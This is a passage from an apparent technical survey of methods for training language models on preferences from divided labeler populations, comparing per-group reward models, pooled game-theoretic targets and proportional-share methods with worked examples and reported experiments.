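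EM could separate the groups in this example because the data linked five choices to each labeler. If the same 25 choices, 14 of them for the long answer, had come from 25 anonymous labelers, EM would stop after one round from the same starting guess. It would put the first group at 51 percent of the population and the two groups' chances of choosing the long answer at 66 and 46 percent. If it started from chances of 90 and 10 percent, it would stop at a share of 55 percent and chances of 92 and 12 percent. Both solutions predict exactly the 56 percent that the developer observed, so the data can't show which is right.

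An even split can come from indifference, a clash between two camps, or labelers who choose at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that developers cannot distinguish these cases using anonymous votes, although they should respond differently to each.

Asking labelers the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. Suppose each choice is scored as +1 or −1, and *m* is the average answer a labeler would give if asked the same question many times. The variance of *m* across labelers, τ, measures lasting disagreement. If μ is the average answer in the population, two different labelers disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one labeler asked twice gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The gap between the two rates is therefore τ/2.

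In the two-group panel, two randomly chosen labelers disagree about A and B 48 percent of the time, but no labeler changes their answer when asked again, so the gap between the two rates is 48 percentage points. If every labeler instead chose A with probability 0.6 each time, both rates would be 48 percent and the gap would be zero. Repeated questions don't show how many labelers were indifferent, so the developer also needs to offer a "no preference" option.

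Measuring τ precisely for one pair of responses can take many repeated answers. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 15,000 to classify a pair with 95 percent confidence when its values lie 0.1 from the cutoffs. In their simulations, where the differences were larger, 64 or fewer were enough. Averaging the gap over many prompts takes far fewer answers and still shows whether the dataset contains lasting disagreement worth modeling.

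Linked choices on different prompts can also identify groups if each labeler stays in one group throughout and makes enough choices, the groups differ, and a labeler's choices are independent once the group is known. The three unknowns in the two-group example are one group's share of labelers and each group's chance of choosing the long answer. With two choices per labeler, the data show only how many labelers chose the long answer zero, one or two times. These counts add up to the total number of labelers, so they give only two independent numbers. At least three linked choices per labeler are therefore necessary.

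Binary comparisons can be enough to identify hidden groups when a dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), however, argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons are not enough and that developers need rankings of three responses, each of which contains three linked choices. A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also calls rankings of three or more responses necessary.

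Strong assumptions can sometimes replace links. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that if there are exactly two groups and each follows its own Bradley-Terry model, pooled preferences almost always determine both sets of scores and the groups' shares. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) contrasts this property, called *generic identifiability*, with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions apart from swapping the groups' names. With n responses there are 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 pooled preferences. The method therefore needs at least five responses, because four give only six pooled preferences for seven unknowns. It also relies on the exact shape of the logistic curve, which real labelers may not follow closely enough.

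Models that give each response an average reward and a variance to represent disagreement have a related problem. Doubling every difference between averages and quadrupling every variance leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* sets the scale with two extra labels per response, one for whether its value exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. In the paper's experiments, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so they may not reflect how much people disagree.

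### Thin data and the number of groups

Once the groups are known, the developer can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to each group's comparisons. A small group may have too few for a reliable fit. One remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each group's estimate toward the pooled one:

group estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × pooled estimate, with ω = D/(D + V).

D is the variance of the true values across groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. The same formula works for individuals. If people's offsets have a variance of 100 and the noise in one rating has a variance of 400, the average of four ratings has a sampling variance of 100, so ω is one half. With 16 ratings, ω rises to 0.8.

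Raj used this method to adjust a shared reward model's scores to each PRISM participant. Fitting each person separately took about 20 ratings to match the pooled adjustment. Shrinkage beat the pooled adjustment from five ratings onward but did worse with about three. It also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of participants. Shrinkage moves estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, which is a poor estimate for anyone with unusual preferences.

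Another remedy is to let groups share part of the model. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), all groups share one network that turns a response into a set of features, and each group has its own weights on those features. So labelers who disagree about how much detail they want can still help the shared network learn to recognize detail.

The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Another group is worth adding only if it clearly improves predictions for labelers left out of training. For each of these labelers, the developer uses some of their choices to estimate group membership, predicts the rest, and compares the accuracy with a pooled model's on the same choices. Fit to the training data can't determine the number of groups, because an extra group can always improve it, even if the group isn't real. Testing on new choices from labelers in the training data shows only how well the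 models predict those particular people's choices.

### What labeler information buys for a single model

Some developers know about the groups but need one language model for everyone. Shirali and colleagues propose that this model should maximize the average reward across user types. They prove that a developer cannot learn even which of two responses has the higher average reward from anonymous comparisons alone.

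A population split 60–40 in favor of A over B shows why. If every labeler has the same mild preference, A's reward is higher by 0.41. If instead three-quarters of labelers choose A 80 percent of the time and the rest choose B 999 times in 1,000, the pool is still 60–40, but B's average reward is higher by 0.69. The Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as strong preferences, but a labeler may be consistent only because they are careful.

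Shirali and colleagues work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the pooled preference as σ(d), where d is the difference in average reward and σ is the logistic function. When labelers differ, a better approximation is

pooled preference ≈ σ(d) + ½σ″(d) × V,

where V is now the variance of the reward difference across labelers. Estimating V requires only pairs of comparisons linked to the same person, with no names or group labels. The researchers train a model to predict how often one person would make both choices in such a pair, and use it to estimate how strongly a person's answers would agree if they judged the same pair twice. This is essentially the lasting disagreement that Saravanan and colleagues measure with repeats. The correction is only approximate, and it is least reliable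 when labelers are far apart.

Even much richer data create a problem for DPO-style training. Suppose one member of each of K equally common types judges every pair. If each type follows a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are

exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × … × exp(d_K) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K),

where d₁ is the first type's reward difference, and so on. Among unanimous votes, the log-odds are therefore K times the average reward difference. A developer can learn the best language model by training on the unanimous votes alone.

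Using only unanimous votes discards most of the data when opinions differ. If every type were evenly split, only 12.5 percent of votes among four types would be unanimous, and 0.2 percent among ten. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that works directly on the language model's probabilities and reaches the right answer with enough data must ignore every vote that is not unanimous. This is because the chance of a mixed vote depends on each type's own rewards, while the language model's probabilities reflect only their average.

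A developer can remove majority cycles from the data by fitting a separate reward model for each annotator type, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel every comparison before training. This uses all the votes, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

### Matching, sampling, showing several answers and protecting the worst-off

Matching each user to a group gives people the most of what they want, if the match is right. In the two-group panel, all 100 labelers would get their first choice. EM's method of calculating membership probabilities also works for new users. In the EM example, a user who chooses the long answer once is 93 percent likely to belong to the first group. Real groups are usually less distinct. If two equally common groups choose the long answer 60 and 40 percent of the time, it takes about 30 choices to reach similar confidence.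 *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids fixed groups by training one model to infer a new person's rewards from a few example choices.

When the developer knows nothing about a user, the system can pick a group at random in proportion to its size. The two-group panel would then get A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Both groups' favorites appear, but the 40 labelers who rank A last would still get it most of the time. Sampling suits requests where variety is valuable, such as story ideas.

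The system could also show an answer from each group and let the user choose, or combine them into one response that covers several views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends this for open-ended advice and policy questions. The user has to read more, and the approach works only with a small number of groups.

A fourth option is to train one language model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF, which *SharedRep-RLHF* extends. It chooses the response distribution π that solves

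max over π, min over groups u, of the average reward r_u under π.

Suppose the labelers in the two-group panel again value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. The MaxMin solution is to give A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, so each group gets two-thirds of the maximum value. The groups' sizes don't affect the solution, so it would be the same with a 99–1 split.

Comparisons alone can't determine this solution. Adding 0.5 to all the smaller group's rewards changes none of its choices, because choices depend only on differences between rewards. But the solution would then give A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. A developer who uses MaxMin needs some other way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

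### Reward ensembles that match the votes

Two recent methods are meant to give the benefits of per-group models without identifying any labeler. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* fits a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of labelers who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

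Two models fit the two-group panel with no error if one has the ranking ABC and weight 0.6 and the other has the ranking BCA and weight 0.4. The best single ranking, ABC, matches everyone's preference for B over C but is off by 40 percentage points on both comparisons with A, so its average squared error over the three comparisons is 0.107.

A small set of models can approximately match the population's preference shares. One way to build such a set is to draw k labelers at random and use each one's preferences as a reward model with weight 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k models must do at least this well on average across pairs. With 25 models, the root-mean-square error of that set is at most 10 percentage points, regardless of how many labelers or responses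 there are.

Finding a perfect match is much harder than proving that one exists. The paper shows that the problem is NP-hard, even for a single prompt whose pooled preferences are known exactly. Its training method therefore adds models one at a time:

1. Fit the first reward model to the vote shares, rather than to each pair's majority winner.
2. Calculate how far the current set's prediction is from the vote share on each pair.
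3. Train another model on these errors, so that it concentrates on the pairs the set gets most wrong.
4. Add it to the set, readjust all the weights, and repeat until error on new data stops falling.

The researchers trained sets of up to eight models, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries had human votes, and PersonalLLM had scores from ten reward models. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had lower calibration error than any single model could achieve by always picking one side. Gains tapered off at about six models.

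The best single ranking is an easy standard to beat because it always picks a side, while an ordinary reward model predicts probabilities. For the two-group panel, the fitted Bradley-Terry model has an average squared error of about 0.031, compared with 0.107 for the best single ranking. The experiments therefore don't show that the sets of models predict vote shares better than one well-fitted reward model. Their advantage is that each model in a set can be used to train a language model with a coherent point of view.

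These points of view may not belong to any real group. A set of models that matched the alternative panel from the first section would be perfectly calibrated for the cyclic panel, because the two panels have the same pooled preferences. If the developer sampled from this set, C would appear 15 percent of the time, although 25 percent of the cyclic panel ranks C first. The paper acknowledges that pairwise votes aren't enough to determine how many people would choose each response from a longer list.

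It also proposes removing outlier models, which disagree with the population far more often than the best available model does. This might catch a model that endorses something most people find abhorrent, but it could also remove a genuine minority. If 95 percent of labelers share one ranking and 5 percent hold the reverse, the minority's model disagrees with a random labeler 95 percent of the time, while the majority's model disagrees only 5 percent of the time. The minority's model would count as an outlier even under a rule that allowed five times the lowest possible disagreement, or 25 percent.

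### Estimating group sizes from pooled comparisons

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a group as all the labelers who share a first choice, and aim to give each group's favorite a share of the output proportional to the group's size. They call this *population-proportional alignment*. Pooled comparisons narrow the range of possible group sizes but don't determine them exactly.

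Labelers who rank response y first prefer it to every alternative, so they cannot outnumber the people who prefer y in any single comparison. The group's share is therefore at most

u(y) = the lowest share that y receives against any other response.

The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the two-group panel the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 100 percent, so the output matches the groups exactly. In the cyclic panel they add up to 115 percent:

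| Response | Share against each rival | Limit u | Share of output | Labelers who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 45% | 45% | 39% | 40% |
| B | 40%, 70% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 55%, 30% | 30% | 26% | 25% |

The close match is partly luck, because the alternative panel with the same pooled preferences would get the same output, although 45 percent of its members rank A first, 40 percent B and 15 percent C. Still, the method guarantees that every group's favorite gets at least its fair share divided by the sum of the limits. Here that minimum is 87 percent of the fair share, and a developer can calculate this figure without knowing the groups.

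The guarantee weakens as the list of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of a fair share. Near-copies are a particular problem for language models. If the two-group panel's list had ten wordings of A, and labelers were evenly split on every pair of wordings, each wording would have a limit of 50 percent. Together the wordings would make up 93 percent of the output, and B's share would fall from 40 to 7 percent. To prevent this, the developer would have to merge equivalent answers before applying the method.

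The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise its favorite above (1 + w)/2 of the output. For a group of 40 percent, the limit is 70 percent.

A setting called β shifts the output toward responses with higher limits by making each response's probability proportional to u × exp(βu), where u is its limit. At β = 10, the two-group panel would get A 92 percent of the time. As β grows, the output settles on the response with the highest limit. This is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because only a Condorcet winner can have a limit above one half. No method can guarantee every group a share and also always give the Condorcet winner.

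Kim and colleagues tested the method with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At β = 0, every group's favorite film got at least 49 percent of its fair share. A reward-trained policy and a game-theoretic policy each gave at least one group's favorite no chance. But the method's win rate against randomly chosen films was lower, at 59.9 percent compared with 77.8 percent for the reward-trained policy.

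Results with a 3-billion-parameter language model were less clear. On prompts where simulated labelers differed in the style they preferred, the worst-served group got 50 percent of its fair share, compared with 38 percent under DPO. When the labelers differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the figures were 14 and 13 percent. GPT-4.1 both supplied these preferences and classified the responses, so its errors may have hidden part of the effect.

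### What experiments have found

Other experiments compare a pooled model with one that allows for differences between groups, individual raters or strengths of preference. These experiments use different measures, so the rows of this table are not comparable.

| Study | Data | Differences modeled | Pooled baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirali and colleagues | Chatbot prompts with simulated labelers | Three types, who prefer long, short or medium text | 89.6% accuracy | 93.9% |
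| Shashidhar and colleagues | Reddit summaries, 21 labelers | Two clusters | 52.1% accuracy | 53.2% and 52.7% |
| Raj | PRISM, 1,394 participants | Each person's offset and slope | Error of 25.5 points | 23.3 points |
| MixDPO | PRISM | Strength of preference | 51.1% win rate | 59.6% or 62.3% |

The gain in the first row comes from training a reward model on unanimous votes. When the researchers trained the language model directly, agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The researchers defined the groups themselves, so the groups were known to exist, and their preferences depended only on length. The test also favors the unanimous votes, because each vote required at least three labels, while the pooled baseline used one per comparison.

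The second experiment used real labelers, but it is weak evidence for clustering. Shashidhar and colleagues report gains of about one percentage point or less, without margins of error. All three models were barely more accurate than chance, so none had learned much about the labelers' preferences. If each cluster's model was tested only on its own cluster's choices, the gains could also have occurred because some choices were easier to predict.

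Raj's 8.6 percent reduction in error is much better established. The reduction was 7.6 percent when the test used each participant's later ratings and 9.7 percent in PluriHarms. But the method predicted which of two responses a person prefers no better than the pooled model did. Both were right 68.3 percent of the time, because stretching or shifting someone's scores doesn't change their order. Most of the gain came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. The experiment therefore shows that people use rating scales differently, which matters when a developer pools raw scores, but it provides little evidence that groups want different answers.

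*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number to convert a difference in reward into a probability of choosing the better response. MixDPO draws this number from a lognormal or gamma distribution, which it learns during training. Because the number is always positive, everyone in the model still ranks the responses in the same order. MixDPO therefore could not represent the two-group panel any better than a single reward model.

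Its results varied widely. The table shows win rates for Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, against the same model before preference training. With Llama-3.2-1B, the gains on PRISM were only about three points, within the margin of error for 425 test prompts. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, the gamma version did much worse than ordinary DPO, with 58.2 percent compared to 69.3 for Pythia and 54.9 compared to 71.6 for Llama.

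GPT-4-Turbo judged all of these contests, and one judge's verdicts can't show whether a divided population is better served. Imai and colleagues therefore also measured, for different demographic groups, how much more probable each trained model made the responses the group's members had chosen than those they had rejected. With Pythia on PRISM, these margins improved on average for every demographic attribute they examined. But a method that trains more aggressively can widen the margins without ranking the chosen response higher in more cases, so this too is limited evidence that minorities gained.

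## When per-group models beat a pooled game-theoretic target

Most experiments compare per-group models with an ordinary reward model rather than with a pooled game-theoretic target. We can make a first comparison with that target using the two example panels, where it is easy to count how many labelers would get their first choice.

### First choices in the two panels

The table compares four methods, all without a penalty for moving away from a starting model. In the cyclic panel, each group consists of the labelers who share a first choice. The average value assumes that each labeler's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to them.

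| Method | Two-group panel: first choice | Average value | Cyclic panel: first choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 40% | 0.70 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Pooled game-theoretic target | 60% | 0.60 | 35% | 0.50 |
| Sampling groups in proportion to size | 52% | 0.64 | 34.5% | 0.51 |
| Per-group models, always matched correctly | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

In the two-group panel, the reward model always gives B, which 40 labelers rank first, and the game-theoretic target always gives A, which 60 rank first. Sampling gives the larger group its favorite 60 percent of the time and the smaller group its favorite 40 percent, so labelers get their favorite 52 percent of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Per-group models give everyone their favorite if the system knows each person's group.

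Suppose instead that the system matches each user correctly with probability *q*. A user matched to the wrong group gets the other group's favorite, so the share of users who get their first choice is 0.6*q* + 0.4*q* = *q*. Per-group models beat the game-theoretic target only if *q* is above 0.6. With two groups like these, the threshold is always the larger group's share, because a system with no information about its users could assign everyone to the larger group and be right that often. If the split were 90–10, *q* would have to exceed 0.9, and even perfect matching would gain only 10 percentage points.

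A system that always guesses that a user belongs to the larger group is right 60 percent of the time. How much it must learn about the user to do better depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. If the larger group chooses long answers 60 percent of the time and the smaller group 40 percent, one recorded choice doesn't improve accuracy. Three choices raise it to 65 percent, five to 68 percent and 25 to 85 percent. If the groups choose long answers 87 and 10 percent of the time, as in the earlier clustering example, one choice raises accuracy to 88 percent.

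In the cyclic panel, the game-theoretic target gives A, B and C in the proportions 4 to 1 to 2. The share of labelers who get their first choice is (4 × 40 + 1 × 35 + 2 × 25)/7, or 35 percent, so the break-even is 0.35. That threshold is too low for a developer who knows the groups, because giving everyone A would give 40 percent their first choice. The mixture also ties with each of the three responses, and therefore with a response picked at random, so it is worth no more than a random pick when the drop in value from first to second choice equals the drop from second to third.

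### What first choices leave out

Counting only first choices gives a second choice no value. Suppose instead that a labeler's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In the two-group panel, a mismatched labeler from the larger group then still gets 0.5, while one from the smaller group gets nothing. The per-group models average 0.3 + 0.7*q*, where *q* is the share of labelers matched to their own group's model. This exceeds the game-theoretic target's 0.60 once *q* passes about 43 percent, and the reward model's 0.70 once *q* passes about 57 percent. A developer who accepted these values should give a user A only if that user is at least two-thirds likely to belong to the larger group, and otherwise give B. Comparisons alone can't show whether the values are right.

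The count also omits harm to other people. A group of users may prefer a chatbot that writes cruel messages for them, and the people who receive those messages are not among the labelers. Pooled targets omit the recipients too, but the other labelers can outvote the group. Matching removes that check, so a developer who uses it needs limits that apply to every group.

### Experiments on the same data

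The film experiment by Kim and colleagues is the clearest direct test. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew 100,000 comparisons from people's film rankings and used them to train three policies. The game-theoretic policy beat a randomly chosen film 77.1 percent of the time, almost as often as the reward-trained policy and much more often than the population-proportional policy. But only the population-proportional policy gave every group's favorite film some of its fair share.

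The win rate in this test favors reward training by design, because the Borda score measures how often an option beats a random rival. The fair-share measure likewise favors the proportional method by design. How much groups gain by misreporting their preferences was less predictable. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favorite by 6.1 percentage points on average under reward training and 1.2 points under the game-theoretic target. The gain was less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that leans slightly toward popular films.

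The language-model experiments in the same paper compare the proportional method only with DPO, not with a game-theoretic baseline. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors. The proportional method gave the worst-served group 8.8 percent of its fair share and DPO gave it essentially nothing, but DPO had the higher win rate, 85.7 percent compared with 61.6 percent.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a maximal lottery with a group-aware version called a robust lottery. Both choose among existing AI models on a leaderboard instead of training a new one. The robust lottery maximizes the win rate under the least favorable reweighting of the groups. A setting from 0 to 1 limits how much weight can move between groups. At 0 it is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at 1 only the worst-served group counts. In the two-group panel,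 the lottery at 1 would choose A and B half the time each, whatever the sizes of the groups.

The researchers used 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over several models. On votes held out from the calculation, the robust lottery had a higher win rate in the worst-served group and a slightly lower one in the best-served groups. Its win rate also differed less between the original and held-out votes, by about 2 percentage points compared with 6 for the ordinary lottery. The pattern was similar in HUMAINE, another collection of chatbot comparisons, with voters grouped by ethnicity.

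The held-out votes make this result fairly convincing, but the evidence that language groups prefer different models is weaker than it looks. In the most divisive of the 253 pairs, English speakers preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the three other language groups preferred Gemini, based on only 5, 10 and 17 votes. Because the researchers chose this pair for its disagreement, chance probably explains some of that disagreement.

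*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, with three simulated groups of annotators who preferred detailed, concise or balanced text. For each of 8,000 prompts, a pooled Nash policy and a robust one chose among eight continuations. The pooled policy was designed for groups of equal size, and the robust policy was designed to withstand preferences some distance from that case. The researchers then varied the groups' sizes at random. The population preferred the robust policy to the pooled one in at least 76.6 percent of the mixes at every setting in the main comparison, and in up to 98.6 percent when the mixes stayed close to equal.

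Differences between groups alone can't explain figures this high. If the pooled policy were an exact solution with no penalty, no rival could beat it in an equal mix of the groups. The preference between two policies changes linearly with the mix, so a rival could win in only about half of the nearby mixes. Much of the advantage must therefore come from the penalty, imperfect training or ties, which the researchers count as wins. Training for larger shifts in preferences also made the robust policy win less often.

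Ahmed and colleagues also trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and asked three outside AI judges to compare the results. The judges preferred the robust policy in five of six comparisons, with win rates from 57.7 to 73.2 percent, and the sixth was a tie. Cycles can't have affected the results much, because only 1.4 percent of triples were cyclic under the preference model used for training. However, different AI judges are a poor substitute for different groups of people.

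In a fourth comparison, the coffee simulation by Brodkey and colleagues, the worst-served group also did better when the policy could respond differently to different groups. In all four comparisons, the group-aware method performed best on the measure it was designed to improve.

Few studies directly compare per-group models with a pooled game-theoretic target, perhaps because researchers usually treat cycles and divided populations as separate problems. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) covers games on general preferences and conflicts between groups under separate headings. Some game-theoretic papers claim to handle both. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) has each policy compete against a population of opponents and reports better results than two-player methods when annotators differ, but it doesn't compare the method with per-group models.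 No published experiment appears to match real chatbot users to per-group models and compare the result with a pooled game-theoretic target.

### When the system doesn't know the user's group

Showing users several answers avoids the matching problem, because users can pick the answer they prefer. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a system that offers *k* answers and wins if a random user likes one of them at least as much as a competing system's single answer. They prove that the best win rate such a system can guarantee is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is two-thirds for two answers and 90 percent for nine. A system can reach this guarantee by drawing the answers independently from one suitably trained model.

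Extra samples from a game-theoretic policy may add nothing. If 51 percent of people prefer A to B, the policy gives A every time, and the other 49 percent would prefer a competitor that always gives B. In the two-group panel, two answers from the policy would both be A, so 60 percent of labelers would see their first choice. Two independent draws from a 60–40 mix of A and B would raise that to 76 percent, and showing one of each would raise it to 100 percent.

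Cai and Zheng also show why adding players doesn't necessarily help. If each player's reward is their average win rate against the others, the ordinary two-player solution is still an equilibrium. Their version instead compares each player's answer with all the other players' answers at once. A player then gains by offering something the others don't, which keeps minority favorites among the players' answers.

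### One answer for everyone

Some answers can't vary by user, such as a company's public statement or a chatbot's default style for people it has no information about. Per-group models can still generate candidates, but somebody then has to choose among them, so the developer still has to aggregate the groups' preferences at that stage.

Postponing aggregation can still change the result. In the two-group panel, the groups' favorites are A and B, and A beats B by 60 to 40. A reward model fitted to this shortlist would also choose A, because B's advantage in the full set came entirely from beating C, which is not on the shortlist. In the cyclic panel, however, the groups' favorites are A, B and C, so the majorities among them still form the original cycle.

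One option is a rule called Nash social welfare, which picks the choice with the highest product of people's utilities instead of the highest sum. It is unrelated to the game behind Nash learning. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, apply it to users who each have their own Condorcet winner. In the two-group panel, A would give 40 labelers a value of zero, making its product zero, so the rule picks B. Doubling one group's values wouldn't affect this choice, but adding a constant to them could, so the developer still has to decide what counts as zero. Learning the fair choice from comparisons is also slow. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that in the worst case the total shortfall over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

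Xiao and colleagues propose *group preference matching*, a criterion that requires the mix of responses to be fair to subgroups even when the pooled preferences fit no single set of scores. They prove that exactly one mix satisfies it and that ordinary RLHF does not produce that mix. The criterion suits a default that many people will sample many times, because different answers can then appear in suitable proportions, but it is much less useful for a statement that a company publishes only once.

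Connected models may also settle on a shared answer without anyone having chosen the aggregation rule. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies several models that each learn from their own preference data while observing the others' outputs. In one example, a central model strongly prefers response X, and two others mildly prefer Y. The outcome depends on two design choices: what each model has to stay close to and which responses it has to beat.

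| Each model stays close to | Each model tries to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own starting point | A fixed set of responses | The models disagree |
| An average of the models it observes | A fixed set of responses | All three choose X |
| Its own starting point | The other models' current responses | The models still disagree |
| An average of the models it observes | The other models' current responses | All three choose Y |

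X wins in the second row because the strength of a preference counts. The central model's rewards favor X by 6 points, and the other models' rewards favor Y by 1 point. The central model has a quarter of the influence, so the weighted totals are 1.5 for X and 0.75 for Y. In the last row, only the chance of winning a comparison counts, and even the strongest preference can raise that chance by at most 0.5 above even. The central model therefore adds at most 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, for X. The others add 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, for Y, so Y wins.

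Cycles return under the rule in the last row. If the models' combined preferences have no ties and no Condorcet winner, the models can't converge on a single response, although their combined output, averaged over time, comes close to a maximal lottery. Starting the models from separate points avoids this, but only because they then disagree permanently.

Another approach makes one person or body responsible for the shared answer. Formenti and colleagues argue that a preference probability should ideally represent one decision maker's uncertainty about which response is better, rather than the share of annotators who preferred one. The annotators' votes would inform that decision maker but not determine the result.

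### Objections to per-group models

Per-group models may rely on stereotypes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model told a user's demographic group may respond to a stereotype of that group instead of to observed preferences. It adds that a model can match the overall spread of opinion while misrepresenting particular groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for assuming that each community's model represents the community well, which is hard to test. Developers can reduce the danger by grouping people by their choices and checking each group's model against choices from members it wasn't trained on. This seems a good solution where such choices exist, but it doesn't help with new users, for whom demographic details may be all the system has.

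Group boundaries can also be arbitrary. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena's voters by language because the data had no other information about them, not because language is the most important difference. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use groups. It learns a set of directions along which preferences vary, then steers the model toward an individual user's preferences. This suits gradual differences, such as how much detail people want. But the system still has to learn each user's position along those directions, so the break-even problem remains.

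The lack of data from small groups is harder to fix. The LMArena analysis has 2,565 votes on Chinese prompts, or about ten for each pair of models, so the standard error on a close contest is about 16 percentage points. Sharing part of the model across groups may not help much. In one test in *SharedRep-RLHF*, sharing raised the win rate of a minority that made up 1 percent of the population only from 33 to 34 percent.

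Collecting more data from small groups is a more promising remedy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a developer with a limited budget for feedback. Choosing feedback to maximize average utility can leave some groups' needs unmet even when the budget could cover everyone's, and giving those groups more weight can correct this. Until the data improve, the pooled model may serve a small group better than the group's own model does.

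A matched model may also give people more of what they already believe. This is mostly harmless for matters of taste, but on a factual or political question, a user's first choice may be the answer that agrees with them, and the measure used in this section would count that answer as a success. A developer can limit matching to style and level of detail, use one model for factual claims, and have the system present the main views on contested questions to everyone. This solution is persuasive in principle, but style and substance are not always easy to separate. For example, a request for a reassuring tone can change which risks a medical answer mentions.

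Members of a group also disagree with each other. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users have a Condorcet winner but Spanish-speaking users have a majority cycle, so dividing the population doesn't remove the cycle. Disagreement within groups also limits how much correct matching can help. Suppose one group makes up 70 percent of the population and 75 percent of its members prefer A, while 75 percent of the other group prefer B. Overall, A beats B by 60 to 40. If the system identifies a user's group correctly 80 percent of the time, 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65 percent, of users get their favorite. Perfect identification would raise this only to 75 percent, and below 70 percent accuracy the pooled target would do better. Developers should therefore measure how often people get the answer they prefer, rather than how often the system identifies their group correctly.

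### A decision procedure

Three measurements are enough to choose a method for most kinds of prompt.

1. **Measure how divided labelers are.** Ask some questions twice to separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency, and find the share of labelers whose first choice the pooled target gives. If that share is 90 percent, even perfect matching can gain only 10 points. If most disagreement comes from labelers who contradict themselves, separate models would mainly fit noise. In either case, use one pooled model, unless a small group has a lot at stake.

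2. **Measure how well the system can know a user's group.** Use labelers whom the developer left out of training, and give the system only the information a new user would provide. Count how often it picks the person's favorite, and compare this with the pooled target's result for the same people. If the pooled target satisfies 60 percent, it takes about 360 labelers for a result of 65 percent to be two standard errors higher.

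3. **If different users can get different answers, compare those two results.** If matching does clearly better, use per-group models, with a shared answer for users whom the system can't place. Otherwise, show an answer from each large group. Where there is room for only one answer and variety is valuable, sample the groups in proportion to their sizes.

4. **If everyone must get the same answer, check for a Condorcet winner.** Use a panel large enough for the result to survive resampling. If there is a winner, the game-theoretic target will select it. A reward model may be the better choice if broad acceptability matters more than majority support, but only if the set of responses it compares is a sensible one. If there is no winner, the game-theoretic target gives a mixture, which works for a default that many people will sample. For a single public statement, choose the response whose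 worst defeat is narrowest, or let an accountable person decide.

The check for a Condorcet winner comes last because it doesn't determine whether per-group models are useful. Correct matching would give 40 more labelers their first choice in the two-group panel, even though that panel has a winner, and 65 more in the cyclic panel. If the cyclic panel needed a single answer, the last step would be to choose A, which loses only once, by 55 to 45.
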